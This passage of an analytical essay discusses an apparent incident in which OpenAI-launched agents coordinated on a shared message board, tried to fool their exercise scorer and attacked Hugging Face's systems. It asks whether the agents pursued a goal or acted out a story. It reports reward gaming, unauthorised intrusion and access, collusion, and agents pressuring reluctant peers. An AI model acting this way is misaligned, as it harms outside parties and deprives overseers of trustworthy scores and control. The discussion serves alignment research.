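One reply to the sceptics is that role-play with real tools does real harm, just as an actor who fires a loaded gun on stage may kill someone, whatever the actor intended. This is right about safety, since Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion whether or not the agents wanted anything. But sceptics can accept this point, and Sornette and colleagues, for example, call concern about such behaviour "operationally justified".

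The reply doesn't answer the sceptics' point about explanation, because real harm can occur without a goal behind it, as when a dam bursts. The case that the agents pursued a goal in the breach rests on how their conduct fitted their mistaken beliefs and adapted to obstacles. It would be just as strong if they had attacked a harmless copy of Hugging Face.

The sceptics can still explain a good deal about the breach. OpenAI had given the agents the exercises they were working on, so Summerfield and colleagues could say that they were following instructions too persistently. Keeping promises, deferring to coordinators and putting pressure on reluctant colleagues are common patterns in human writing, as Sornette and colleagues would expect. Even the agents' excitement, as when one wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", is familiar from science fiction. But these explanations concern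 who set the goal and where the strategies came from, and the agents could still have been trying to pass the exercises.

A competing explanation would be that the agents were acting out a story about a rebellious swarm. Researchers could compare the two explanations by telling similar agents that the scorer checks only the final answer. Agents trying to pass should submit it and stop, while agents playing rebels might carry on. METR's investigation made no such comparison, which is one of the weaknesses Summerfield and colleagues criticise. The investigation did find that one leading coordinator seemed to lose interest once the attack revealed no connection with the exercises. That fits the goal of passing, but the coordinator's record ends soon afterwards, and it may have run out of budget.

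Costa also worries that talk of machine motives lets companies escape blame. She compares it to saying that an atomic bomb had a crisis of misalignment and went off by itself. Only days earlier, OpenAI had paused some evaluations after agents gained unauthorised access to one of its own systems, and it then approved the restart. But attributing a goal to the agents doesn't excuse the company, because it has more reason to restrain agents if they have a harmful goal.

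How systematic the agents' conduct was depends on which agents are counted. More than 90% of the 533 agents that were active on the message board in the hours before the attack joined it, so joining was clearly the normal response among agents that had found the others. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most of them never took part in the exchange of messages.

The breach also counts as misalignment under nearly every definition. OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the exercises, but they tried to fool the scorer and attacked an unrelated company. Many recognised that this was out of scope, and one refused, which shows that the agents could hold back. The breach also meets definitions that require a wrong goal, in the thin sense, if the agents were trying to get a pass by any means.

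It is less clear whether the model pursues that goal generally or did so only on this task. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the rest came from an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Researchers would have to give that model different tasks and scorers to find out whether it pursues high scores wherever it can. METR could not run the model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.
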